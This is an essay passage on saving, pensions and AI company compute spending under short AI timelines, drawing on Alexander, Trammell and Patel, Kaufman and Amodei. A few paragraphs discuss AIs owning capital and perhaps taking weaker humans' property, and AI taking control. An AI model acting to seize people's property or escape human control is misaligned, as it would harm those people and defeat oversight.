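Scott Alexander ridiculed the fear that a few oligarchs will capture everything in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks such futures are a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and unlimited plenty, and that even then a little charity from the oligarchs would make everyone else rich. The title is a joke about the unlucky, who would get a moon in a galaxy belonging to Dario Amodei, who has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

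Alexander made the case more soberly in *Open Thread 415*. If AI never makes human labour obsolete, there will be no permanent underclass, at least for that reason. If it does and the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market today becomes $2.5 million. Someone with no savings could stay as well off as now if 1% of the new wealth were redistributed, or 0.0001% after millionfold growth. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. He recommends having savings for the transition, because workers in the first industries AI disrupts could run out of money before the disruption ends. Beyond that, he thinks entering this future with tens of millions of dollars instead of hundreds of thousands would bring little except pride.

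His arithmetic shows that rescuing everyone would be cheap, but not that anyone will do it. It also depends on listed shares growing as fast as the economy. If they grew only tenfold while private companies took the rest of the growth, the $25,000 would become $250,000, and drawing 4% a year would give $10,000. That income would help a great deal if prices fell, but not much if rent still cost what it does today.

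Readers argued over the same point on Astral Codex Ten. One said frantic saving is pointless because citizens can vote themselves a basic income if the present political order survives, and there is no reason to expect anyone to respect their property rights if it doesn't. Another asked why citizens would vote for a basic income in future when they won't now. A third observed that once people can no longer withhold their labour, their income will depend entirely on politics.

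The dilemma leaves out societies that protect property and neglect the poor, as Victorian Britain did. It also applies better to Americans than to most other people. The Indian doctor who saves for a slow transition can't vote for a tax on companies in California, and the Indian government might struggle to pay a basic income if its own tax base had shrunk. Foreign shares may be the doctor's only claim on AI profits that doesn't depend on the generosity of foreign voters.

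### Trammell and Patel on inequality

The most developed argument that capital will decide everything is *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It starts from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and the workers who can use them earn more. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, which supports this view, at least for the United States.

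Once robots can use tools in place of workers, accumulating more tools no longer raises wages. Trammell and Patel expect the share of income that goes to owners of capital, historically between 20% and 40% in rich countries, to approach 100%. Ownership is already very unequal. The richest 1% of American households hold 54% of household-owned stock, and the poorest half hold 1%.

The gap would then compound. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20% a year, and one reinvests half of its income and the other a quarter. After fifty years the first family is about ten times richer. In an economy without wages, nobody could catch up by working hard. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) cites a model by the economist Caballero with a similar loop. In that model, AI shifts income to capital, and the wealthy save differently from everyone else. Together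 with asset values, these effects can sustain a permanently high level of capital.

Trammell and Patel propose a global, progressive tax on capital. They advise individuals to start accumulating capital as early as possible, get into private AI companies, and take unusually large risks. They warn that "you will probably go bust", but say this is the only hope of catching up. The advice is for people who care about their share of the world's wealth, not about having enough to live on. It is a poor argument for an ordinary pension, since pension savers want above all to avoid going bust. Trammell later added a note to the essay saying that absolute wages might even be very high under full automation, in which case people who only want a comfortable life would not need to rush to build up capital.

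In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share could rise a long way, but argues that reaching 100% requires one of two extreme conditions. Either people no longer have a comparative advantage in any task, or capital keeps earning enough to attract new investment however much of it already exists. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes last year's machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year. If savers want another 3% to 5% for waiting, new chips must always earn about a third of their price per year, or investment slows down. Albrecht thinks capital's share might stop at 60% or 70%, with workers still earning wages. He adds that a heavy tax on capital would hurt those workers by leaving them with less equipment.

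A saver doesn't need to settle this dispute, because wages could fall even in an outcome that Albrecht considers moderate. They would fall if labour's share of income dropped from 60% to 30% and total income less than doubled. The speed of growth therefore matters as much as labour's final share.

### Would the shares still be worth anything?

Savings made before the change help only if their owner still needs money afterwards and still owns the shares.

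Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that people will need the money. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he asks whether it matters who owns the robots if every material desire has been met. He also expects some work to survive because people will keep paying for human company, art and conversation. Sun's objection to this kind of optimism is that many people can't afford the human version. When her therapist doubled the hourly rate, she stopped going and talked to Claude, Anthropic's AI, more often. Thompson mentions in a footnote that he is encouraging his daughter to pursue art and is also working hard to build up capital for her. He appears to consider abundance likely but not to want her to depend on it.

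Redistribution would also reduce the need for savings. Trammell and Patel think it could become easier, because a government would no longer have to reward hard work with high incomes. But owners can move capital to countries with lower taxes. If investments return 100% a year, an owner who sends all new investment to such a country will have twice as much there as at home within a year. A progressive tax would mostly spare small savers, though, so someone with an ordinary pension might keep it and also receive a basic income.

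In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects more fundamentally to what Trammell and Patel assume, including that people survive, that they rather than AIs own most of the capital, and that everyone keeps respecting property. If AIs can own things, he expects them to invest better than people and end up with nearly everything. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. *on owning galaxies* blames a lack of imagination for the belief that AI shares will buy moons and galaxies.

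In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the researcher Guive Assadi argued that AIs with property of their own would have a reason to leave human property alone. They would want their own property to be secure, and taking people's might disrupt the capital markets they depended on. If AIs did leave it alone, people could live off their investments even if AIs had no use for their work. The argument seems strongest while human holdings are a large part of those markets. An AI that could take a small, clearly separate group's property without alarming other owners would have less to lose, and Mowshowitz points out that powerful groups have often done this to weaker ones.

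Most of these critics reject the idea that today's shares will confer ownership of galaxies for millennia. A pension has to last only two or three decades, and a reserve for the transition even less. Someone can think that human property law won't last a century after superhuman AI arrives and still expect a brokerage account to work in 2034. The shorter timescale hardly helps someone who expects machines to take control within months of surpassing people.

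Expropriation also affects only some of the futures in which savings would be useful. The saver in the previous section gave a 20% chance to an ordinary world and 13% to a disruption without wages. If they think their shares would be worthless in a third of those disruptions, the chance that savings matter falls only slightly, from 33% to about 29%.

### What to own

If AI succeeds, what people own could matter more than how much they have saved. The household with wages and $125,000 in shares had a slightly higher income after wages collapsed. If it had held bonds paying a fixed $5,000 a year instead of the shares, its income would have fallen from $55,000 to $30,000. Long-term bonds would also lose value if interest rates rose as they do in Maresca's model. A bond that makes its only payment after thirty years, bought when the rate was 3%, would lose about 92% of its price if the rate rose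 to 12%.

Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to do badly as investments because they play no part in building or running AI. Homes and other property make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. But people who own their home outright need less income to get through several years without work.

Investors who buy shares only in AI companies could miss out if the profits from AI go to other businesses. Trammell and Patel note that railways enriched the people who shipped goods on them more than the people who built them. A fund that owns the whole stock market holds both AI companies and the businesses that use AI, so its owner doesn't have to guess which will benefit. Alexander points out that anyone can buy shares in Google, or invest indirectly in OpenAI and Anthropic through Microsoft and Amazon, but he advises against putting 75% of one's money into Google.

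Even a large holding of listed shares can't fully replace lost wages if much of the profit goes to private companies. *Hedging the Singularity* models households that can buy public AI shares but not the private stakes that gain most from automation. Households that want protection also bid up the public shares, which makes the hedge expensive. The part of the economy closed to small investors is also growing. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

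The right number of AI shares also depends on a person's job. A translator whose income would shrink as AI improved has a good reason to hold more than average. An engineer at an AI company has a reason to hold fewer, because their salary and unsold stock already depend on the company's success.

Shares are a poor choice for money that someone may need next year. Trammell and Patel expect automation to raise the dividends from a broad fund, but warn that share prices could fall, partly because investors would discount future profits at higher interest rates. A worker who lost a job then would have to sell at low prices, so the emergency fund should stay in cash even if AI is about to make shareholders rich.

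High returns on shares would make each dollar saved more valuable, but would also reduce how many dollars a person needs to save. In the two-period model, the saver with a 13% chance of disruption and no state pension in that future should save just over the normal amount if γ is 3 and savings only keep their value. If the savings are in shares that grow tenfold in the disruption, the best amount drops to about 54% of normal, because a small holding would be enough to live on. If γ is 1, the two effects cancel and the best amount is 48% of normal in both cases. The prospect of a boom in shares therefore gives a cautious person a reason to own some shares, but not to save more.

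Critics can therefore fairly test anyone who says they are saving because AI will make capital all-important by looking at how those savings are invested. A broad share fund fits that explanation, but someone who keeps everything beyond an emergency fund in cash and long-term bonds has prepared for a different future from the one they describe.

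## When is it worth paying to keep options open?

A saver who can't tell which future to prepare for can save in a form that lets them change their mind, and accept any lower return or inconvenience that comes with it. Option value is the value of being able to decide later, when one knows more. It is separate from the fear of poverty behind the calculations of how much to save, and it can favour saving even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

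### Waiting for information

Economists developed the idea for irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied it to wild land. Suppose a government can build on a valley now, or leave it wild and decide again in ten years. Building is worth 10. Keeping the valley wild for good is worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances, and in ten years the government will know which. If it had to make a final choice today, it would build, because 10 beats an average of 8. If it waits, it can build if the wild valley is worth 0 and preserve it if it is worth 16, for an average of 13. The government should therefore wait unless it would lose more than 3 by going ten years without the buildings.

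Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula, which for the valley becomes

option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve]),

where E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Here that is 13 − 10. The result is never negative, because someone who waits can still make the choice they would have made anyway. It also doesn't depend on how much anyone dislikes risk.

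Businesses face the same problem. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that firms can't recover most of what they invest but can often delay. Suppose a factory costs $1,000 and makes one item a year, which sells for $100. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building today has an expected profit of $100. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $295 today. Building now would give up the option to wait, which Pindyck calls "killing" it, so the firm should wait even though the factory already looks profitable.

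Fisher shows that the two problems are mathematically the same. Waiting has value only if information will arrive, and the information has value only if the person can still act on it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whatever the government decided. News about AI fits that assumption, since it arrives whether or not anyone pays into a pension. But someone who wonders whether they would enjoy being a doctor may have to start training to find out.

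### Five years of saving

Suppose a 37-year-old expects to know by 42 whether her forecast of superhuman AI was right. Until then, she can save $10,000 at the end of each year or spend it. At 5% a year above inflation, her savings would reach about $55,000 by 42. They would grow to about $187,000 by 67 if she left them alone, enough for roughly $7,500 a year in retirement. If she spends the money instead, she gets $50,000 worth of holidays, childcare or free time by 42.

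If AI has stalled by then and she has spent the money, she can still catch up by saving an extra $3,900 a year until she is 67, or about $98,000 in total. That is expensive but bearable while she has a salary. She can no longer collect her employer's matching contributions or use the tax allowances for those five years, though. If she instead loses her job to AI at 45, she can't catch up at all.

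Suppose that at 42 she learns that AI will transform the economy within two or three years. If she saved, she has $55,000, slightly more than she put in, and can spend it immediately. She has lost only the things that were worth more to her at 37, such as time with a small child. In this example she can postpone most of her spending, but she can't go back and save money she has already spent.

The argument works only if the saver gets enough warning to use the money. Say she gives a 20% chance to futures in which she will need the money in old age, and each dollar saved would do three times as much good then as a dollar spent now. If she couldn't touch the savings before 67, a saved dollar would be worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 of a dollar spent today, so she should spend. Now suppose she can withdraw the money early, and in three-quarters of the other futures she would get enough warning to enjoy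 it as much as she would today. A saved dollar is then worth 0.6 + (0.8 × 0.75) = 1.2, and she should save. If she would get enough warning in only a quarter of them, the figure is 0.8 and she should spend. So the argument is weak for anyone who expects AI either to kill everyone without warning or to bring abundance overnight.

Keeping the option open is also worth paying for only if she learns something over the five years. If she is certain of a constant 7% yearly chance, she won't, and her chance of an ordinary world at 67 rises only from 11% to 16%, because fewer years remain. But if she is 80% confident in Amodei's figures and otherwise expects 1% a year, five uneventful years would raise that chance from 15% to 37%. Critics can therefore ask anyone who defends a pension as an open option what they expect to learn, by when, and what they would do differently.

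### Kaufman on retirement accounts

Kaufman's *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) argues that people in the United States who expect superhuman AI soon are often mistaken to keep all their savings in ordinary accounts. Some do so because American law penalises many withdrawals from retirement accounts before age 59½, which makes these accounts seem a poor way to keep options open. Kaufman thinks that even strong optimists and pessimists about AI have a large enough chance of wanting money in retirement to plan for it. He also thinks that owners can access the money more easily than they suppose, and that the law protects it better than ordinary savings.

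Kaufman mainly compares an ordinary investment account with a Roth 401(k), which people fund from income they have already paid tax on. Growth in the Roth account is tax-free if they follow the rules. He points out that capital gains tax on an ordinary account also falls on inflation. An investment of $10,000 that merely keeps up with 3% inflation for ten years grows to about $13,400 and gains no purchasing power, but a 15% tax on the gain would still take about $500.

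People can get their contributions out early by moving the account into a Roth IRA, a similar account held outside their employer's plan. The current rules support Kaufman on this. According to the IRS's *Ten differences between a Roth IRA and a designated Roth account*, an early withdrawal from a Roth 401(k) counts partly as contributions and partly as taxable gains, while withdrawals from a Roth IRA come from contributions first. The 37-year-old could therefore withdraw her $50,000 of contributions at 42 without tax or penalty. Ascensus' *Unraveling the Mystery of Roth IRA Distributions* (2025) explains that the owner has to keep track of the contributions, so she would need good records.

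She might also have to leave her job first. The U.S. Department of Labor's *FAQs about Retirement Plans and ERISA* explains that 401(k) plans often pay out when an employee leaves, and may pay current employees who have reached age 59½ or suffer hardship. Employees always own what they contribute, but some plans make them wait three years to own any of the employer's match, or six years to own all of it. Someone who expects only two more years of ordinary work can't assume they will own the match.

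Under the IRS's *Publication 590-B*, gains in a Roth IRA become tax-free only if the account has passed a five-year test and the owner is at least 59½, is disabled, has died, or is buying a first home (up to a lifetime limit of $10,000). The five years start with the first contribution to any Roth IRA, so time in a 401(k) doesn't count. Kaufman wrote that five years after opening an account, people have ways to take gains out tax-free before 59½, including "substantially equal periodic payments", a series of regular withdrawals based on life expectancy. He was wrong about those payments, which avoid the 10% penalty but, as the Journal of Accountancy confirms, leave the gains taxable as income.

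The payments are also a poor fit for short timelines. Under the rules in the IRS's *Substantially equal periodic payments*, they must continue for five years or until the owner is 59½, whichever is later. A 42-year-old would be committed for more than 17 years, and if she changed the payments, she would owe the penalties she had avoided, plus interest. In the IRS's example, a 50-year-old with $400,000 can take between about $11,000 and $22,000 in the first year. At the higher rate, someone who expected the world to end in five years could withdraw little more than a quarter of the money by then.

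Even so, withdrawing early from the Roth IRA would cost the 37-year-old little. If she emptied it at 42, she would owe about $1,700 on about $5,300 of gains, assuming a 22% income tax rate plus the 10% penalty. In an ordinary account with a 15% capital gains tax, she would owe about $800. Withdrawing early would therefore cost her about $900 more with the Roth, while keeping the money there until 67 would save her more than $20,000 in tax. If a dollar is worth as much to her at 67 as at 42, the Roth is the better choice as long as she has more than about a 4% chance of leaving the money there until 67.

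The exemptions from the penalty are less helpful to people who expect AI to take their jobs. The IRS waives the penalty on one emergency withdrawal a year of up to $1,000, on withdrawals from an employer's 401(k) by people who leave that job at 55 or later, and on IRA withdrawals that unemployed people use to pay for health insurance. But losing a job before 55 doesn't alone qualify for an exemption, so a worker who needs rent money would have to rely on cash, ordinary investments or Roth contributions.

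Savers now have more protection from creditors than Kaufman described. He wrote that bankruptcy law protects about the first $1.5 million, but the Judicial Conference of the United States raised the limit to $1,711,975 in *Adjustment of Certain Dollar Amounts Applicable to Bankruptcy Cases* (2025). The limit applies only to IRAs, and employers' plans have no maximum, according to FuturePlan's *IRA Bankruptcy Exemption Increases*. Berger adds, in *Higher IRA Federal Bankruptcy IRA Protection Limit Became Effective on April 1*, that money moved into an IRA from an employer's plan doesn't count towards the limit.

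Lawsuits are different. Kaufman says that someone who wins a lawsuit against you can take your IRA but not your 401(k). Nolo, a publisher of legal guides, says more cautiously that employer plans covered by federal pension law are generally safe and that other accounts may not be. Moving money into an IRA to make it accessible could therefore expose it to a lawsuit.

Kaufman also says that means tests, which limit help to people with little money, generally ignore retirement accounts but count ordinary investments. One partial exception is the CSS Profile, a financial aid form on which some colleges ask about retirement savings. Exempting retirement accounts could matter a great deal if AI took millions of jobs and the government helped only people who had used up their other savings. But he gives no source for the general claim, and each programme has its own rules. He expects future rules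 to favour retirement accounts too, which is plausible but uncertain, since a government short of tax revenue might seek money from those accounts first.

Kaufman limits his advice to long-term savings, not money that someone expects to need soon, for example for a house. He says that other tax-advantaged accounts may suit some people better and that he isn't a financial adviser. His advice also depends on American law. In countries where nobody can withdraw from a pension before old age, savers who want flexibility have to give up the pension's tax relief.

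### Houses, degrees and children

Most large decisions include some steps that are easy to reverse and some that aren't. Buying a house, for example, is expensive to reverse. Suppose buying and later selling a $400,000 house costs $32,000 in fees and taxes. Spread over fifteen years, that is about $2,100 a year, but over three years it is almost $10,700 a year. Someone who thinks AI could force them to move for work within three years therefore has a good reason to rent, while someone who would stay in the same town whatever happened has much less reason to.

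Paying off a mortgage early can be harder to reverse than taking one out, because the owner can get the cash back only by selling or borrowing again, and banks are reluctant to lend to people who have just lost their jobs. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, an account of his family's finances in 2025, Kaufman plans no expensive work on the house because he doesn't want to lock up money in it. A reader suggested paying off the mortgage in case AI made bank records unreliable. Kaufman replied that he and his wife already legally own the house, and that if ownership ever became unclear, he would expect possession to settle most disputes.

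Students can usually leave a degree partway through, which makes starting one less risky than it looks. Suppose a four-year degree costs $40,000 a year, including lost wages, and raises lifetime earnings by $300,000 if AI doesn't take over the profession. The student thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will take over, and expects to know after two years whether it will. Committing to all four years would lose $10,000 on average. But if the student can leave after two years, enrolling is worth $30,000 on average, because they avoid paying for the last two years if AI takes over.

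Waiting two years before enrolling would be worth even more, $70,000, if the degree kept its full value, but it might not. A student with a short timeline should expect the years just after graduation to be the most reliable, and waiting gives up two of them. If the delay reduced the $300,000 by more than $80,000, enrolling now would be better. Doctoral students who leave early to join AI companies face a similar choice, and a leave of absence, if the university allows one, keeps many more options open than resigning.

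Having a child is irreversible, but the decision can't be postponed indefinitely. A 28-year-old woman who waits five years to see how AI develops will probably still be able to have a child, while a 39-year-old may not. Some people pay to freeze eggs or embryos to keep the option open, though this doesn't guarantee a child. Waiting is useful only if some news about AI would change the decision, so a couple who would want a child in any case gain nothing from it.

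Children also differ from pensions in that much of their value to parents comes in the early years, so a short future removes less of it. But a couple who expect AI to kill everyone within ten years may decide, for the child's sake, not to have one, and they can't determine whether that is right by calculating the value of their own options.

### When the chance may expire

The government in the valley example could still build ten years later, but some chances don't last. A parent who puts off a year at home with a three-year-old can't have that year later, with or without AI. An option is also worth nothing to someone who dies before using it. So a person who expects a sudden catastrophe should be more willing to spend money on things they can't do later.

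Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, applied this reasoning to charity. They had given away half of their income since 2014, but in 2025 they drew on savings to donate 81%, about $11,900 a month. Kaufman believes that transformative AI is coming very quickly and that this is a critical period for preventing a disaster. He also expects people enriched by the AI boom to start giving more soon, so donations now can help build organisations that will use that money well. The philosopher William MacAskill argues more generally in *When should an effective altruist donate?* that if donors who share your aims will have more money later, the best projects are likely to need yours most now.

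Kaufman thinks savings would improve his family's lives only if AI turned out not to matter much, which he considers increasingly unlikely. In 2024 he gave about a 10% chance that AI, war or another major event would make everything strange within two years. He now puts the chance of substantial change by 2028 at about 55%, mainly because of AI, though he warns readers not to put much weight on his numbers. He and Wise had been contributing the maximum to their retirement accounts, but he has concluded they should stop so they can donate more.

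This fits his earlier advice better than it first appears. In 2024 he compared places to keep long-term savings, and in the later post he compared saving more with giving more. A person can reasonably prefer a retirement account to an ordinary one and a donation to both. He and Wise have already prepared for an ordinary old age. If they paid off their mortgage, they would have about $1 million left. Withdrawing 4% of that a year and continuing to rent out parts of their house would give them almost $100,000 a year before tax. More savings would add little to their security, while they believe a donation could help prevent a catastrophe.

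Their finances don't fully match the reasoning. In 2025 they put about $4,300 a month into retirement accounts while taking $6,400 a month from other savings, so they were using up money they could easily reach while adding to money they couldn't. Those contributions were pre-tax, so the tax-free withdrawals Kaufman described for Roth accounts wouldn't apply. He expects to have given away all their non-retirement savings by 2028. In an emergency, they would then depend on their salaries, rental income and retirement accounts that are costly to withdraw from early.

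Kaufman's main argument also leaves out the possibility that people lose their wages to AI, even though he gives 35% to "weird" outcomes by 2028 in which people are alive but things aren't clearly good. He discusses this risk in a footnote, where he doubts that moderately higher savings would help much. He may well be right about his own case, since he has $1 million. A reader with far smaller retirement savings, who replied that the post made them slightly anxious, has a much weaker case for stopping contributions.

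Having limited time to act can reverse the advice to wait. In an example of MacAskill's, a donor can fund a project worth 1 today or wait for a better one worth 2, which has a 10% chance of appearing each year. The best existing project loses 20% of its value every year. The better project has a 52% chance of appearing within seven years, so waiting that long is worth 2 × 0.52 = 1.04, slightly more than giving now. Waiting is worth more if the donor can wait longer.

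MacAskill treats the chance that a catastrophe makes the money worthless as only a mild reason to give early, citing a review of climate economics that assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction. Short timelines make this risk much larger. Suppose a donor will wait as long as it takes for the better project, but each year there is some chance that AI arrives and ends every opportunity to help. Waiting is better than giving immediately if that chance is below about 9% a year. At 0.1%, waiting is worth 1.98, compared with 1 for giving immediately, and at 7% it is worth 1.14. At 20%, close to the pace implied by the three-year end of Amodei's hunch, waiting is worth only 0.57, so giving immediately is better.

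Donors who haven't settled on a charity sometimes use a donor-advised fund, which lets them give up the money and collect the tax relief now but choose the charity later. MacAskill recommends these funds to people who fear they will spend the money on themselves. The funds don't help when the time to prevent a disaster is running out, because the money can't help prevent it until it leaves the fund. The donor also can't withdraw the money to pay the rent.

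## Why would an AI company that expects superhuman AI soon limit its spending on computers?

An AI company has to order computers a year or two before it knows how many it will need, whereas a donor can hold money back until a good project appears. The company will have to turn customers away if it orders too few, but if it orders too many and revenue comes late, it may go bankrupt before its forecast comes true. Dario Amodei expects extremely capable AI sooner than most forecasters do, yet in early 2026 Anthropic was spending less on computers than some of its competitors. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him why in their February interview, Amodei defended his caution in unusual detail.

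### Amodei's answer

Patel argued that an AI that could do everything a Nobel Prize winner does would earn trillions of dollars, so a company that expected one soon should want the biggest data centre it could get. Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure about the diffusion lag, the time between AI gaining an ability and that ability producing large revenue. Even if AI could invent a cure for every disease, someone would have to manufacture the drugs and get them approved. Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone.

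Software spreads faster than medicine, but not instantly. A programmer can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, right away, but a large company first has to put it through legal and security checks, justify spending perhaps $50 million, and work out how 3,000 developers will use it.

Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. Companies hire people all the time, he argued, and an AI should be easier to take on than a new employee because it can read a company's entire message history in minutes and every copy has the same knowledge. Amodei pointed to Anthropic's sales, which had grown about tenfold a year for three years and reached an annual rate of $9 billion to $10 billion by the end of 2025. He considered that extremely fast, but not infinitely fast. Patel's comparison is a good reason to expect a shorter lag once AI can do a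 whole job, but it doesn't show that the lag will be zero, and Amodei's argument holds even if the lag is only a year or two.

Amodei then considered what would happen if Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold for two more years, reaching an annual rate of $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To be ready, Anthropic would have to commit in advance to $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total. If revenue turned out to be $800 billion instead, he said, there was "no hedge on earth" that could save the company.

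That example is overstated, because a company with $800 billion of revenue could probably raise $200 billion from investors. His other examples are stronger. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach only $250 billion by the end of 2027, leaving a shortfall of $750 billion a year. If the growth came a year late, the shortfall would be $900 billion, far more than any company has ever raised.

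Amodei's forecast supports this caution. On the figures used earlier, if his even odds refer to three years, his "country of geniuses" has a 21% chance of arriving within one year, or 29% if they refer to two. Suppose Anthropic had ordered a data centre in February 2026 that would open two years later. The AI would have had a full year to earn money before the data centre opened only if it arrived by February 2027. Even someone who fully accepted Amodei's forecast should have put the chance of that at less than one in three.

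### Patel's rejoinders

Patel answered that the AI wouldn't have to wait for customers. If JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to employ it, it could start its own companies, or do Anthropic's research and produce even better AI. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of computing a year would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei agreed there would be some gain, but not enough to justify spending that would destroy the company if the AI arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

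Amodei also thinks research has diminishing returns, because a model's performance improves roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used to develop it. Raising a $50 billion research budget to $70 billion would produce only a slightly better model, so the extra $20 billion might do more good serving customers or paying engineers. Patel replied that even the diminished return on a genius could be very high.

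Internal research could make the computers valuable without any outside customers, as Patel says. But suppliers want cash every month, and a research breakthrough brings in none until someone buys the result or invests in the company. Anthropic could pay for a trillion dollars of research only if investors were as confident in the forecast as Amodei is.

Patel's other objection is harder to answer. He argued that if the AI is at most three years away, the company should want $10 trillion of computing by 2029, and its plans looked far too small for that. Amodei answered with figures for the whole industry, using electricity use, the usual measure of data centres. He estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, roughly tripling each year to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5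 trillion a year. At the same prices, Patel's $10 trillion would require at least 670 gigawatts, more than twice what Amodei expected the entire industry to have.

Patel then estimated that Anthropic itself might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, costing about $100 billion a year. Amodei wouldn't give figures but said Patel's were "too small", and later evidence supports him. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimated from Anthropic's contracts that the company's capacity would grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. Broadcom, which makes chips for Anthropic, indicated that its contracts alone would account for 5 gigawatts of demand in 2027 and 10 in 2028. At Amodei's prices, 30 gigawatts would cost $300 billion to $450 billion a year.

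Patel also asked why Anthropic had told investors that it expected to make a profit from 2028, just when it might have a country of geniuses to invest in. Amodei said that profit in this industry depends mainly on errors in predicting demand. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 billion on computing and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, so the company makes $50 billion. If demand is higher than expected, fewer computers are left for research and profit rises. If it is lower, the company has plenty of computers for research but loses money.

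Patel said all this seemed compatible with believing that trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei disagreed. He found it hard to imagine that AI wouldn't bring in trillions of dollars before 2030, even if the country of geniuses arrived only in 2028 and its revenue took two years to follow. This prediction limits how long he can use the diffusion lag to defend limited spending, because if he still believes it in 2028, he should be ordering computers for a market worth trillions.

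### The stock-ordering rule

Businesses have a textbook rule for this problem, named after a newspaper seller ("newsvendor") who buys papers in the morning and can't return the unsold ones. Let U be the profit lost for each paper too few, and O the loss on each paper too many. Ordering one more paper is worthwhile as long as the chance of selling it, times U, is greater than the chance of not selling it, times O. The seller should therefore keep adding papers until

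chance that demand is no higher than the order = U/(U + O).

If each unsold newspaper costs the seller three times as much as each missed sale, the right side is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The seller should order enough to meet the 25th percentile of demand, not the median, and should expect to run out three days in four.

Suppose that a company with $10 billion of annual revenue expects to grow at the same rate in each of the next two years, and thinks that rate is equally likely to be two-, four-, six-, eight- or tenfold. After two years, its annual revenue would be $40 billion, $160 billion, $360 billion, $640 billion or $1 trillion. With the same three-to-one costs, it should order enough computers for $160 billion, less than half of its median forecast. An outsider who had heard only about the one-in-five chance of $1 trillion would look at that order and think the company didn't believe its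 own forecast.

The three-to-one ratio is an assumption, however, and Amodei's own example leads to the opposite conclusion. In his example, each dollar of computing for customers brings in $3, so buying a dollar too little loses $2 of profit, while buying a dollar too much wastes $1. The rule then gives 2/3, so the company should order more than its median forecast.

Long contracts change the result again. If a company commits to $1 of computing a year for five years and demand never comes, it loses $5. If it orders too little and needs a year to get more, it loses $2, so the rule now gives 2/7, or 29%. But if demand comes one year late, the company wastes only $1 and should still order generously. So Amodei's fear of a one-year delay makes sense only if that year could bankrupt the company.

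Bankruptcy costs much more than idle computers, because the owners also lose all the company's future profits. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can order computers and gain $300 billion if revenue arrives on time, but will go bankrupt if it doesn't. The order is worthwhile only if the chance of revenue arriving on time is above 77%. Amodei forecast a far lower chance for orders starting in 2027.

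An exception is a company that cares only about its shareholders, which could prefer a reckless order for computers to a less risky one, if its suppliers let it. Shareholders can't lose more than the whole company, so once an order is big enough to ruin it, doubling the order adds nothing to their loss if things go wrong. Lenders and suppliers take the additional loss.

Cheap borrowing makes caution less necessary. If the same company could borrow $100 billion at 9% to cover a one-year delay in revenue, the delay would cost it $9 billion in interest instead of $1 trillion, and a 3% chance of revenue arriving on time would be enough to justify the spending. But loans often become expensive when a borrower most needs them. *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (UA.News) reports that Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's lease payments in notes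 that can be converted into shares. The notes carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert them at 85% of the market price. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets.

Being able to resell or cancel also reduces the loss from ordering too many computers. If a surplus computer would have cost the company 3 but can be rented out for 2, the loss falls to 1, and the company in the three-to-one example should order for the median. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026).

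Most of its other computers would be harder to get rid of. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that the Google-designed chips Broadcom makes are riskier to re-let than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them. If AI revenue arrives late for the whole industry, every company will be trying to rent out its spare computers at the same time.

### Did Anthropic buy too little?

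Anthropic's revenue in 2026 grew almost as fast as in the optimistic scenario that Amodei had refused to rely on. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the company had told investors its annualized revenue could reach $70 billion by 2028. By August 2026 it was already above $65 billion, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026).

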